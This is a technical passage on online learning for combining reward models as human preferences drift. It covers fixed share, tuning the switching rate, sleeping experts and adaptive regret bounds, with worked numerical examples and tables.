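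It can make sense to give confident models more influence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' rewards is the log-odds of choosing one over the other, so averaging models' rewards averages their log-odds, a method called logarithmic pooling. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) considers one expert who gives an outcome a probability of 0.1% and another who gives it 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 25%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 3%. If both experts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as they predict, the first has strong evidence and the second has none, so 3% is more sensible.

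Without calibration, averaging log-odds can fail badly. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, the learner gives at least half the weight to an expert that assigns a probability of exp(−T) to what happens next, where T is the number of rounds, so the learner loses at least about T/2 nats in a single round. If the other expert assigns 50% in that round and predicts perfectly afterwards, the learner can never make up the loss. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that with calibrated experts, expected regret grows no faster than about √T × ln T. But drift destroys calibration, because a reward model that was right to be confident last year may be just as confident this year and wrong. Mixing probabilities is therefore safer for tracking preferences.

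Mixing the reward models' probabilities is less convenient for training a language model, because the mixed probabilities may not correspond to any set of scores. Suppose that three equally weighted reward models confidently rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The mixture then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of about two thirds. Direct preference optimization needs only to know which response in each pair is preferred, so a developer can use the mixture to label pairs, though some of the labels may form cycles like this one. Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each response. Averaging the rewards is the obvious way to get one, but the regret bound doesn't cover predictions based on the averaged rewards.

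A score that predicts comparisons well could still be a poor training target. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in a thousand. About 20 of 10,000 comparisons would include such a response, which adds little to the total loss. But if a system generates 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and the system would probably keep an overrated one. Reinforcement learning also favors responses that the reward model overrates. The regret bound doesn't rule out this problem, because it averages over the comparisons people happened to make.

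### When no reward model fits

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* argues against keeping several reward models, because developers must specify the set in advance and train another whenever new preferences appear. It proposes a single transformer, the kind of network used in language models, that takes a few of a person's choices as input and predicts the next one without retraining.

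The paper proves that a one-layer transformer given only people's choices can stay wrong about a new type of person, however many choices it receives. This happens because the network applies one fixed linear rule to an average of the choices. The paper presents the failure as a limit of binary choices, but ordinary logistic regression can recover a linear Bradley–Terry reward from enough varied comparisons.

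Adding response times improves accuracy because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so the time indicates the size of the reward gap. In a simulation, accuracy on new types of people rose from 78% to 89%. In data from 42 people choosing between gambles for food, it rose from 63% to 71% with 16 example choices. Response times may be less informative for AI responses, because these take time to read, and the paper acknowledges that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

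A network like this could also join the pool as one more expert, with the latest comparisons as its input. The developer can add other experts later too. To add an eleventh, they can give it a weight of 1/11 and scale the others down. This adds at most 0.10 nats to the learner's regret against any existing expert, and the learner's regret against the new expert from then on is at most 2.4 nats. Growing the pool from 10 experts to 20 this way adds 0.69 nats in total, the same as starting with all 20. Most of the effort goes into noticing that a new expert is needed and collecting the data to train it, and predictions may be bad in the meantime.

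Another reply is to start with an infinite pool. Zhang and colleagues run fixed share over every possible set of weights for a linear model, so no linear preference is missing. But their regret bound includes a term proportional to d × ln T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, that product is about 37,700, more than five times the loss from tossing a coin. For logistic regression, the computing time also grows polynomially with the number of comparisons. The method is more practical with a few features, such as scores for helpfulness, safety and brevity.

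None of these replies removes the main danger, which is that the regret bound holds just as well when every expert is bad. In the running example, suppose that people change their minds before the last 2,000 comparisons and now choose the concise answer 80% of the time. The best of the ten reward models gives the concise answer a probability of 0.4, and the others do worse. Even if the learner starts this stretch afresh with equal weights, it does badly:

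| Predictor | Loss per comparison | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | at most 0.836 | at most 1,673 |
| Best reward model in the pool | 0.835 | 1,670 |
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 1,386 |
| A model that fits the new preference | 0.500 | 1,001 |

The learner's predictions are worse than a coin toss, even though its regret is low, at most 2.3 nats over 2,000 comparisons. Training on them would teach the language model to give the longer answers that people no longer want. LASeR and the reweighted heads depend on the pool in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues require at least one reward model that correlates with human judgement on each prompt. Lee and colleagues found no gain from reweighting on four datasets, and they suspect that their heads could not express the right behaviour there.

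The developer therefore needs to watch the absolute loss as well as the regret. A simple check is to compare the absolute loss with what it would be on average if the learner's own probabilities were right. For a learner that gives the concise answer a probability of 0.4, that expected loss is 0.673 nats per comparison, but the actual loss here is 0.835. Over 200 independent comparisons, the standard error would be about 0.014, so the gap would be unmistakable well before the end of the stretch. The check works best when run separately for each topic, since a failure on 5% of prompts may barely change the overall average.

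Adding an expert that always predicts 0.5 provides another warning sign. If this expert gains most of the weight, no reward model in the pool is predicting better than chance. But it provides no reward signal for training and, like the cautious expert described earlier, can delay a later switch.

A high loss may mean that the pool lacks a suitable expert, or only that the comparisons are hard to predict. If a rater reverses 15% of their answers when shown the same pairs again within a session, and all the pairs are equally difficult, even a perfect model of that rater would have an average loss of about 0.28 nats per comparison. To find the cause, the developer can train a new head on half of the recent comparisons and test it on the other half. If the new head clearly beats the pool, the pool lacked a suitable expert and the head can be added. If it doesn't, the answers may be noisy, or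 the shared network may lack the features that people now care about. If people answer repeated comparisons consistently but no head can predict their answers, the developer probably needs to retrain the whole network.

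## Running fixed share and setting the switching rate

Fixed share moves a little weight between experts after every comparison, so an expert that has predicted badly for a long time keeps some weight and can recover quickly when people's preferences shift toward its predictions. Herbster and Warmuth introduced the algorithm in a conference paper, *Tracking the Best Expert* (1995), and gave a fuller account in a journal article with the same title (1998).

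### Two updates per comparison

The developer starts with equal weights and chooses a switching rate α, the assumed probability that the best expert changes between one comparison and the next. After each comparison, the learner makes two updates:

1. The loss update is the one that exponential weights already makes: multiply each weight by exp(−loss) and rescale.
2. In the share update, each expert gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the other N − 1 experts divide equally.

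An expert with weight w after the loss update ends the round with

(1 − α) × w + α × (1 − w) / (N − 1)

Suppose that three reward models judge pairs in which one answer is concise and the other detailed. They give the concise answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. People choose the concise answer twice, then change their minds and choose the detailed one twice. With α at 0.1, which is far too high for real use but makes the sharing visible, the weights develop like this:

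| Comparison | Learner's probability for concise | Choice | Weights after loss update | Weights after share update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Concise | 0.533, 0.333, 0.133 | 0.503, 0.333, 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.602 | Concise | 0.669, 0.277, 0.054 | 0.619, 0.285, 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.657 | Detailed | 0.360, 0.416, 0.224 | 0.356, 0.403, 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.535 | Detailed | 0.153, 0.433, 0.413 | 0.180, 0.418, 0.401 |

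In the second comparison, the third model keeps 90% of its 0.054 weight and receives 5% of the weight of each of the other two, which brings it to 0.096. After the fourth comparison, its weight is 0.40, whereas exponential weights would have given it 0.23.

The difference grows with the length of the earlier stretch, because the share update keeps every weight at or above a floor of α/(N − 1). With ten reward models and α at 0.0004, the floor is about 0.000044, so a new best expert never has to make up more than about 10 nats. In the earlier example, where preferences reversed after 2,000 comparisons, exponential weights left the new best expert with 1,660 nats to make up. The floor also prevents the program from rounding a weight to zero.

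The share update takes very little computation because fixed share, like exponential weights, keeps one number per expert and does a fixed amount of work on each. When comparing implementations, a developer should check what α means, since in some versions each expert shares with the whole pool, including itself. Koolen's *Machine Learning Theory. Lecture 9* shows that the fraction in those versions must be multiplied by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of experts, to produce the same weights. With ten experts, 0.0004 becomes 0.00044.

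### The tracking bound

Take any sequence of experts that divides the T comparisons into m blocks, with one expert per block. Under log loss, the learner's total loss exceeds the loss of that sequence by at most

ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) − (m − 1) ln α − (T − m) ln(1 − α)

In the running example there are 10 reward models, 10,000 comparisons and five blocks. With α at 0.0004, each term has a simple meaning:

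| Term | What it pays for | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| ln N | Naming the first expert | 2.3 |
| (m − 1) ln(N − 1) | Naming the new expert at each of four switches | 8.8 |
| −(m − 1) ln α | Four switches, each of which had a probability of 0.0004 | 31.3 |
| −(T − m) ln(1 − α) | 9,995 comparisons at which a switch was possible but didn't happen | 4.0 |
| Total | | 46.4 |

Most of the regret bound comes from the timing of the switches. The total bound averages 0.0046 nats per comparison over the whole stream. In the earlier two-expert example, fixed share with α at 1/3,999 has a tracking regret of at most 10 nats, while exponential weights has more than 1,600.

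Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, relate such bounds to the length of a message that specifies the best sequence. In the running example, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick four switching times and five experts, so specifying one takes a message of 44.8 nats. The fixed share bound is only 1.6 nats larger.

Their own method reduces the added loss from returning to an expert that did well before, by sharing weight according to past weights rather than equally. If preferences alternate between two of the ten models, this would save less than 4 nats on identifying experts. But the method's bound counts the timing of the switches twice, at about 35 nats each time, so it would be worth using only with a much larger pool.

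### Why the bound holds

The proof applies exponential weights to an enormous imaginary pool. Koolen's version goes as follows:

1. Treat every possible sequence of experts as an expert in its own right. Ten reward models and 10,000 comparisons give 10 to the power 10,000 sequences.
2. Give each sequence S a starting weight π(S), equal to the probability of producing it by picking the first expert at random and then switching with probability α before each later comparison, to any other expert with equal chance. For a sequence with m blocks, π(S) = (1/N) × (α/(N − 1))^(m−1) × (1 − α)^(T−m).
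3. Run exponential weights on the sequences. As in the static case, the learner's total loss L satisfies exp(−L) = Σ π(S) × exp(−L_S), where L_S is the loss of sequence S. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so L − L_S ≤ −ln π(S).
4. Write out −ln π(S). The result is the tracking bound, term by term.

There are too many weights to store individually, but the learner can keep one total per reward model. Two sequences that now rely on the same reward model make the same prediction and have the same chances of switching next, even if they took different paths, so the learner can add their weights together. Updating these totals by Bayes' rule gives exactly the loss update and the share update.

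The random switching is only used to assign starting weights. Step 3 holds for any data, so people's preferences don't have to change at random, at a steady rate or independently of what the learner does. In *Online Learning of Non-stationary Sequences*, Monteleoni and Jaakkola also note that they use probabilistic assumptions to derive their algorithm, but that its guarantee doesn't depend on them.

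The proof compares the learner with the best sequence of experts. Herbster and Warmuth point out that the algorithm's predictions come close to those of the best sequence, but it doesn't find that sequence. A developer who wants to know when preferences changed, for example to look for a cause, has to work that out separately.

### How wrong can the switching rate be?

The bound is lowest when α equals the actual share of switches, (m − 1)/(T − 1), which is 0.0004 in the running example. Write α* for this value. As de Rooij and van Erven (2009), in *Learning the Switching Rate by Discretising Bernoulli Sources Online*, show, any other α raises the bound by

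(T − 1) × [α* ln(α*/α) + (1 − α*) ln((1 − α*)/(1 − α))]

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the assumed switching rate.

| α | Switches expected in 10,000 comparisons | Bound in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 66 |
| 0.00004 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 0.0004 | 4 | 46 |
| 0.004 | 40 | 73 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 536 |

Overestimating the switching rate adds far more loss than underestimating it. A rate 400 times too low adds 20 nats, while a rate 125 times too high adds 489. When α is too low, the learner incurs extra loss only at the four switches, and that loss grows with the logarithm of the error, whereas an α that is too high adds a little loss on each of the other 9,995 comparisons. For small rates, an overestimate by a factor c adds about (m − 1)(c − 1 − ln c) nats and an underestimate adds about (m − 1)(ln c − 1 + 1/c). With four switches, a tenfold overestimate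 therefore adds 27 nats and a tenfold underestimate adds 6.

These figures are for the worst case, in which every expert but the right one assigns zero probability to what happens. Reward models are rarely that bad, so the real penalty is smaller, but not zero. If two experts predict 0.8 and 0.2 and people choose in line with the first, a switching rate of 0.05 keeps returning weight to the second. The learner then loses roughly 0.03 nats more per comparison than the first expert does, compared with the bound of 0.05. Over 10,000 comparisons, this adds up to about 300 nats.

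Monteleoni and Jaakkola saw the same thing in an experiment on wireless devices, which save power by sleeping and waking at intervals to check for messages. Each of their ten experts was a fixed sleep interval, and they tested the algorithms on four hours of recorded network traffic. Fixed share did better than exponential weights below a certain switching rate, but worse at most other rates. The best rate was extremely low. One recording of network traffic is weak evidence about human preferences, but it confirms that fixed share can do worse than exponential weights when the switching rate is badly set.

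α can also be set too low. At zero, fixed share becomes exponential weights and the tracking bound is infinite. Underestimating the switching rate also raises the bound sharply when switches are frequent. If the best reward model changed 500 times in 10,000 comparisons and the developer had allowed for four changes, the bound would rise by about 1,930 nats. A lower α also lowers the floor on each model's weight, which slows the reaction to each change even where it reduces total loss.

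A developer can get a starting value for α by estimating how many times a year the best reward model changes and dividing by the number of comparisons collected in a year. One change a year at 1,000 comparisons a day gives an α of about 0.000003. Because α is a rate per comparison, sampling the same preferences ten times as often would require an α ten times lower. The test for drift described earlier doesn't supply α, because it measures how many preferences have reversed rather than how often a different reward model becomes the best.

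The switching rate doesn't have to stay constant either. Adamskiy and colleagues analyse a version of fixed share that allows a different rate α in every round. If new rater guidelines take effect on a known date, the developer can set α to 0.5 for the first comparison under them. This adds 0.7 nats to the regret bound whether or not the best expert changes then. At the usual rate of 0.0004, a switch would add 7.8 nats. With either rate, a switch adds another 2.2 nats for identifying the new expert.

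### Ways to avoid guessing

The simplest alternative to guessing the rate is to let it fall over time. Adamskiy and colleagues set α to 1/t at comparison t and give a bound of ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) + m ln T. In the running example that is 57 nats, 11 more than with the ideal rate, and the developer doesn't need to know the number of comparisons or switches. But the rate keeps falling even if people keep changing their minds. Over a million comparisons with a change every 2,000, the bound is about 8,000 nats, compared with 5,400 for the best constant rate. De Rooij and van Erven accordingly recommend falling rates only when switches are few. This is a serious limitation for a reward model that a company expects to maintain for years.

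The learner can also run several copies of fixed share, each with its own rate, and combine their predictions by exponential weights, treating each copy as an expert. With five copies, at rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, the learner loses at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, more than the best copy. The best bound among these five is 48.7 nats, so the total bound is about 50 nats. If the ideal rate falls between two of these rates, using the better of them adds at most about 0.6 nats per switch to the loss.

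Monteleoni and Jaakkola's algorithm, Learn-α, chooses the rates more systematically. It spaces them so that no possible α* is too far from the nearest one, which requires smaller gaps near 0 and 1 than in the middle. About √(2T) rates are enough, or 141 for 10,000 comparisons, and the resulting loss is about 5.5 nats higher than that of the best constant rate. The developer has to state T in advance, but overestimating it does little harm. Planning for a million comparisons and stopping at 10,000 would raise the extra loss to about 7.3 nats and require ten times as many copies.

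The learner can also estimate α without a grid. In Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, it keeps a separate weight for each combination of a current expert and a number of switches so far. For a combination with k switches in t comparisons, it estimates the rate as (k + ½)/t. Compared with using the ideal constant rate, this adds ln 2 + ½ ln(T − 1) nats to the loss, or 5.3 nats in the running example. The number of weights grows with every comparison and reaches 100,000 by the end of the example.

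De Rooij and van Erven designed Refine-Online to be fast and to work without knowing T in advance. It starts with a coarse set of rates and adds finer ones as data arrive. Its guarantee includes a constant of 23.1 nats, and at 10,000 comparisons it allows 34 nats more loss than the best constant rate. The falling rate is much simpler and has a better bound at that length.

| Method | Bound in the running example | Weights to store | What the developer must know |
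|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal constant rate | 46 | 10 | Number of comparisons and switches |
| Falling rate, 1/t | 57 | 10 | Nothing |
| Five constant rates | 50 | 50 | A rough range for α |
| Learn-α | 52 | About 1,400 | Number of comparisons |
| Bousquet's exact method | 52 | Up to 100,000 | Nothing |
| Refine-Online | 80 | Grows with √T | Nothing |

Much of the research on this problem concerns running time, which matters little here. All the copies use the same reward-model predictions, so the reward models run only once per comparison. Updating even 100,000 weights takes far less computing than one pass through a model with billions of parameters. For most developers, the sensible choice is to run a few copies, each with its own constant rate. This is easy to program and adds only a few nats of loss, and the weights of the copies show which rate fits the data. All six methods treat every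 pair of experts alike, whereas richer models of switching can make some changes more likely than others.

### Projection and mirror descent

Besides sharing, a learner can use projection to stop weights from becoming too small. In *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, Herbster and Warmuth (2001) project the weights back into an allowed region after each round. For a pool of experts, this region contains all sets of weights in which no weight is below a chosen floor. The learner picks the point in the region closest to the current weights in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, it raises any weight below the floor to the floor and scales the others down in proportion, repeating this if the scaling pushes another weight below the floor.

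In the example with three reward models, a floor of 0.05 would leave the weights unchanged after the first comparison. After the second, the third model's weight would rise from 0.043 to 0.05, and the other two would shrink by less than 1%. Fixed share moves weight after every comparison, even when no expert is close to the floor. Robinson and Herbster, in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, see this as a reason to prefer projection when adjusting the weights costs money, as it does when trading a portfolio of stocks. That reason doesn't apply to a developer who runs every reward model anyway.

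The two methods look different, but Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analyse them together and obtain almost the same bound for both, with fixed share slightly ahead. Mirror descent is a general method for learning online. Applied to expert weights, it chooses the new weights that minimise

η × (average loss under the new weights) + (divergence of the new weights from the old)

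where η is a learning rate. Without further restrictions, the solution is exponential weights. Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, show that requiring every weight to stay above the floor gives exactly the projection method. They set the floor at m/(TN), which is 0.00005 in the running example and close to the 0.000044 that fixed share maintains.

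The joint analysis also covers targets that move gradually. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compare the learner with a changing set of weights and measure how far those weights move in total, so a slow move from one reward model to another over 1,000 comparisons counts the same as one abrupt switch. However, the comparison is with a weighted average of the experts' losses, not the loss of their blended prediction. A single switch, made when the new model starts to predict better than the old one, should therefore do at least as well as the gradual move. If the developer wants to compete with a blend, it is easier to include a few fixed blends in the pool, as suggested earlier.

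### Losses that need a learning rate

Under log loss, η can stay at 1. This changes if the developer counts errors instead. Suppose that the learner picks one reward model at random for each comparison, with probabilities equal to the weights, and loses 1 if that model's verdict is wrong. The loss update then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss). From the result that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove for losses between 0 and 1, the tracking bound becomes

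[ln N + (m − 1) ln(N/α) − (T − m) ln(1 − α)] / η + ηT/8

where α is the fraction that each expert shares with the whole pool. The expression in square brackets is close to the log-loss bound. A small η makes the learner slow to respond, which increases the first part of the formula, and a large η makes it overreact to noise, which increases the second. In the running example, the best η is about 0.19, and the bound is 484 extra errors in 10,000 comparisons. The static bound for the same loss was 107.

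Better bounds are available if the best sequence of experts makes few errors. If it makes 2,000, one of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' results allows the learner at most 341 more. The ideal η and α depend on quantities unknown in advance, but the same paper shows how to lower both gradually during the run.

Lu and Zhang give a bound that shrinks when each expert's loss changes little from one round to the next, and they recommend it for "slowly moving environments". Noise in human choices cancels most of this benefit, including for a population whose tastes shift over months. When raters choose the concise answer 80% of the time, a model's loss jumps between 0 and 1 with every dissenting answer, even if no preference is changing.

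Herbster and Warmuth's 1998 article has a similar limitation. For losses of at most 1 per round, it gives a variant of the algorithm whose extra loss depends on the loss of the best sequence rather than the number of rounds. This helps greatly when the best sequence is nearly perfect. With human comparisons, even the best sequence keeps incurring loss, so its total loss grows with the length of the stream.

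### What the bound leaves open

The tracking bound limits average prediction loss over the whole run, but not the time the learner takes to respond to any one change, because the 46 nats may fall anywhere in the stream. If the old and new best models predict 0.8 and 0.2, following the wrong one adds 0.83 nats of loss per comparison, so the learner could do so for about 56 comparisons after a single change before using up the 46 nats. If the models predict 0.55 and 0.45, each comparison adds only 0.02 nats, and the learner could follow the wrong one for about 2,300 comparisons. That is longer than any of the five stretches, so the learner could miss one entirely without exceeding the bound. Fixed share also has guarantees for individual intervals, which are more informative here, but they too limit total loss rather than response time.

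The bound also doesn't protect a minority of users. Suppose that 95% of 10,000 comparisons come from people who choose the concise answer 80% of the time, and 5% from people who choose it 20% of the time. The best expert for the pooled stream predicts about 0.8. On the minority's 500 comparisons, it loses about 416 nats more than a model that fits them. This extra loss doesn't count as regret, because the best sequence of experts incurs it too. If the minority came to agree with the majority, the pooled rate would rise only from 77% to 80%, and the best expert would stay the same.

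A developer who can identify the minority can run a separate copy of fixed share on that group's comparisons. The guarantee per comparison is weaker because the bound is averaged over fewer comparisons. With ten reward models, 500 comparisons and four switches, the bound is about 34 nats, or 0.07 per comparison, which is 15 times the figure for the pooled stream. If the minority's preferences change less often, the bound is lower. The separate copy needs its own switching rate, since four changes in 500 comparisons give an α of 0.008 instead of 0.0004.

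## Sleeping experts and restarts

If each group of users has its own copy of fixed share, each copy learns only from that group's comparisons. With sleeping experts, one learner can use all the comparisons, while each specialised reward model is scored only on those it was built for. Sleeping experts also help with drift, because a developer can add imaginary experts that wake up at each moment when preferences might change.

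### How experts sleep

Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), gave a general recipe for turning ordinary expert algorithms, which they call "insomniac", into ones that let experts abstain. Under log loss, a round goes like this:

1. Before the person chooses, the learner finds out which experts are awake. At least one must be.
2. The learner rescales the weights of the awake experts so that they sum to one, and uses them to average those experts' predictions.
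3. After the choice, it multiplies each awake expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened, divided by the probability the learner gave.
4. It leaves the weights of sleeping experts alone.

Suppose general, medical and programming reward models each have weight 1/3, and a medical prompt arrives. The programming model sleeps. The general model gives response A a probability of 0.5 and the medical model gives it 0.8, so the learner predicts 0.65. If the person chooses A, the general model's weight falls to 0.26, the medical model's rises to 0.41 and the programming model's stays at 0.33.

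The bound takes one line to prove. If all N experts start with equal weights, an expert's final weight is

(1/N) × exp(learner's loss − expert's loss)

where both losses count only the rounds in which that expert was awake. No weight can exceed one, so the learner loses at most ln N nats more than the expert on those rounds. This holds for every expert at once and for any pattern of sleeping, provided the learner knows who is awake before it sees the answer.

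Sleeping is better than guessing for a model that applies to few prompts. Suppose a medical model applies to 5% of 10,000 comparisons and has to predict 0.5 on the other 9,500, while a good general model predicts those with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. The medical model would fall about 1,830 nats behind on them, and exponential weights would then give it almost no weight, even on medical prompts. If it sleeps on those 9,500 comparisons instead, they don't reduce its weight.

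Sleeping experts can also represent groups of raters. In the earlier example, the best expert for the pooled stream lost about 416 nats more on a minority's comparisons than a model that fitted them. If the developer adds that model as an eleventh expert, awake only for the minority's comparisons, the learner loses at most 2.4 nats more than the model on those comparisons. To do this, the developer must know which raters belong to the group and have a model that predicts their choices well. When a group leaves, its expert sleeps and keeps its weight in case the group returns, but the members' preferences may have changed by then.

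With many groups, the developer can create one sleeping expert for each combination of group and reward model. Twenty groups and ten models make 200 experts, so the learner's regret is at most 5.3 nats on each group, even if the groups overlap. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) credits Tosh and Hsu with using sleeping experts this way to find predictors that work well on every group in a collection.

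Freund and colleagues also compare the learner with a team of specialists. If exactly one of the k team members is awake in each round, the learner loses at most k × ln(N/k) nats more than the team. For 50 experts, ten for each of five topics, this bound is 11.5 nats in total.

### Virtual experts that wake at each possible change

All these bounds compare the learner with experts whose predictions may become outdated. To follow changes, Adamskiy and colleagues create a virtual expert for every pair of a real expert and a starting time. The virtual expert sleeps until its starting time, then makes the same predictions as the real expert. If the learner has low regret against a virtual expert that wakes at comparison 2,001, it has low regret against the real expert from that comparison onwards.

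Ten reward models and 10,000 comparisons give 100,000 virtual experts, but the learner needs to store only ten weights. All the awake virtual experts that copy the same reward model make the same prediction, so step 3 multiplies their weights by the same number, and the learner can store just the sum of those weights. After each comparison, it updates the ten sums and adds a constant to each for the virtual expert that is about to wake.

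With two reward models and a constant of 1, the sums start at 1 and 1. Suppose the models give the concise answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the person chooses it. The learner predicted 0.5, so it multiplies the sums by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It then adds 1 to each to get 2.6 and 1.4, which are 0.65 and 0.35 of the total. Exponential weights would have moved to 0.8 and 0.2.

Adding the same constant to every sum has the same effect as making every expert share some of its weight. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that the result is exactly fixed share with a switching rate that falls over time. For ten reward models and equal constants, the rate is 0.9/t at comparison t. Varying the constants can produce any sequence of rates up to 0.9.

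Restarting a learning algorithm can be equivalent to fixed share. Hazan and Seshadhri's method, Follow the Leading History, starts a new copy of a learning algorithm in every round and shifts weight towards the copies that predict best. After a change in preferences, a copy that began at about that time has no old evidence to overcome. If each copy runs exponential weights, the newest one spreads its weight equally over the experts. Giving the newest copy 1/t of the total weight therefore has the same effect as taking 1/t of every expert's weight and dividing it equally among all of them. This is again fixed share at a rate of 0.9/t. György, Linder and Lugosi also note that the two algorithms are identical in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2012).

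An earlier construction by Freund and colleagues gave each virtual expert a time to go back to sleep as well as a time to wake. It also needs only one weight per real expert, but identifying both ends of an interval adds a term of more than 2 ln T nats to the bound, where 2 ln T is 18.4 in the running example. Specifying only the wake time halves this term.

### The guarantee on every interval

Adamskiy and colleagues calculated the exact worst-case adaptive regret of fixed share. On an interval from comparison t₁ to t₂, where t₁ is greater than 1, it is

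−ln [ α(t₁)/(N − 1) × (1 − α(t₁ + 1)) × … × (1 − α(t₂)) ]

where α(t) is the switching rate just before comparison t. In the worst case, the expert that is about to become the best gives zero probability to what happens just before the interval. This wipes out its weight, and sharing brings it back to only α(t₁)/(N − 1). During the interval, every other expert gives zero probability to each outcome. The good expert therefore takes all the weight after one comparison, but it gives up a fraction α again before each new one.

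With a rate of 1/t, most of the product cancels and leaves 1/((N − 1) × t₂). For ten reward models and an interval ending at comparison 10,000, the regret bound is ln 9 + ln 10,000, or 11.4 nats. The bound is smaller for intervals that end sooner, so the 11.4-nat bound holds for every interval in the running example that starts after the first comparison. For intervals that start at the first comparison, the bound is 11.5 nats.

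Other rates divide the protection differently:

| Switching rate | Comparisons 1–10,000 | 2,001–4,000 | 8,001–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.0004 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 1/t | 11.5 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 1/t² | 3.0 | 17.4 | 20.2 |

The figures are worst-case regrets in nats. A rate of 1/t² adds only 0.7 nats to the static bound of 2.3 if preferences never change, but it gives much weaker protection against late changes. Adding up the regrets for the five stretches of the running example gives a tracking bound of 46 nats at the constant rate, as found earlier, and 54 at 1/t. The 1/t bound is slightly lower than the general bound of 57 because the earlier stretches end sooner.

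Adamskiy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm has a set of interval guarantees that beats every version of fixed share. The argument starts with intervals of a single comparison:

1. Any expert might be the only one to give the next outcome a probability above zero. To guarantee a regret of at most φ on that comparison, an algorithm must give every expert a weight of at least exp(−φ).
2. The favourite can then have a weight of at most 1 − (N − 1) × exp(−φ), so the algorithm keeps losing a little even while the favourite is right every time.
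3. Adding up these losses gives the least regret the algorithm can guarantee on a longer interval. Fixed share with α = (N − 1) × exp(−φ) achieves exactly this, with φ and α free to change from one comparison to the next.

A better guarantee on one interval therefore means a worse one on another. Even a developer who ignored the first thousand comparisons could not lower the 1/t guarantee by a fixed amount on all later intervals.

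The optimality proof applies to a general game in which the learner sets its weights before it sees the experts' predictions. With human comparisons, the learner sees the predictions first and there are only two possible outcomes, so a better algorithm might exist. Adamskiy and colleagues leave lower bounds for particular mixable losses as an open problem. The upper bounds in the table still hold for comparisons.

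Like the tracking bound, the guarantee is weak on short intervals. If people choose the concise answer 80% of the time, a correct model beats a coin toss by 0.19 nats per comparison. This advantage takes 59 comparisons to exceed 11.4 nats, so on any shorter interval the learner could do worse than a coin toss without violating the guarantee.

A developer who cares mostly about recent performance can use the same guarantee. In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026) weight a loss from k comparisons ago by λᵏ. They show that the resulting discounted regret against any one expert is a weighted average of the regrets against that expert on the intervals that end now. With fixed share at a rate of 1/t, discounted regret after 10,000 comparisons is therefore at most 11.5 nats for any λ the developer chooses.

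### Restarting models that keep learning

Merging the weights works because every virtual expert copies one of ten fixed reward models. Merging fails if each restart produces a reward model that keeps training, since models trained from different starting points have different parameters. The learner would then have to run 10,000 copies by the end of the stream.

For continuous parameters, the usual bounds also depend on the shape of the loss. Early results for general convex losses bounded the regret on every interval by a multiple of √(T ln T), which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual Adaptivity* is uninformative for short intervals. With T = 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 300, ignoring constants, but if the loss per comparison is at most 1, the regret on an interval of 100 comparisons can't exceed 100 anyway. Strongly adaptive regret is a stricter measure that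 requires the bound to shrink with the interval length τ.

*Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and colleagues, 2017) reaches a rate of √(τ ln T) while running few copies. Its algorithm starts copies only on a fixed set of intervals with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the intervals of each length laid end to end. At comparison 10,000, only 14 copies are awake. Any other interval can be split into pieces from this set, with lengths that first grow and then shrink, so performing well on the pieces means performing well on the whole interval.

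The copies are sleeping experts, and Jun and colleagues weight each one using an imaginary gambler who bets that the copy will beat the learner. The gambler stakes a fraction of their wealth roughly equal to the copy's average past advantage. Copies with larger bets get more weight, and the developer doesn't have to set a learning rate.

Jun and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,000 experts and 600 rounds, in which the best expert changed after rounds 200 and 400. Their method adapted fastest to the changes. Fixed share adapted slowest, even though they gave it the number of rounds and switches. It did about as well once it had adapted, and it needed less computation. The losses were averages of random numbers between 0 and 1, so the result doesn't show that fixed share would be slow under log loss.

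*Dual Adaptivity* extends the approach to developers who don't know the shape of their loss. One version runs several learners on each interval, each suited to a different case, and combines all those that are awake. With d parameters, and η measuring exp-concavity as before, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Regret on an interval, without constants | Learners awake at comparison 10,000 |
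|---|---|---|
| Restart at every comparison | (d/η) × ln T for exp-concave losses | 10,000 |
| Coin betting | √(τ ln T) for convex losses | 14 |
| *Dual Adaptivity*, two-layer version | √(τ ln T) for convex losses, (d/η) × ln τ × ln T for exp-concave ones | 126 |

A developer can feasibly train and store 126 learners if each is only the last layer of a reward model, but training and storing even 14 full reward models takes a lot of compute and storage.

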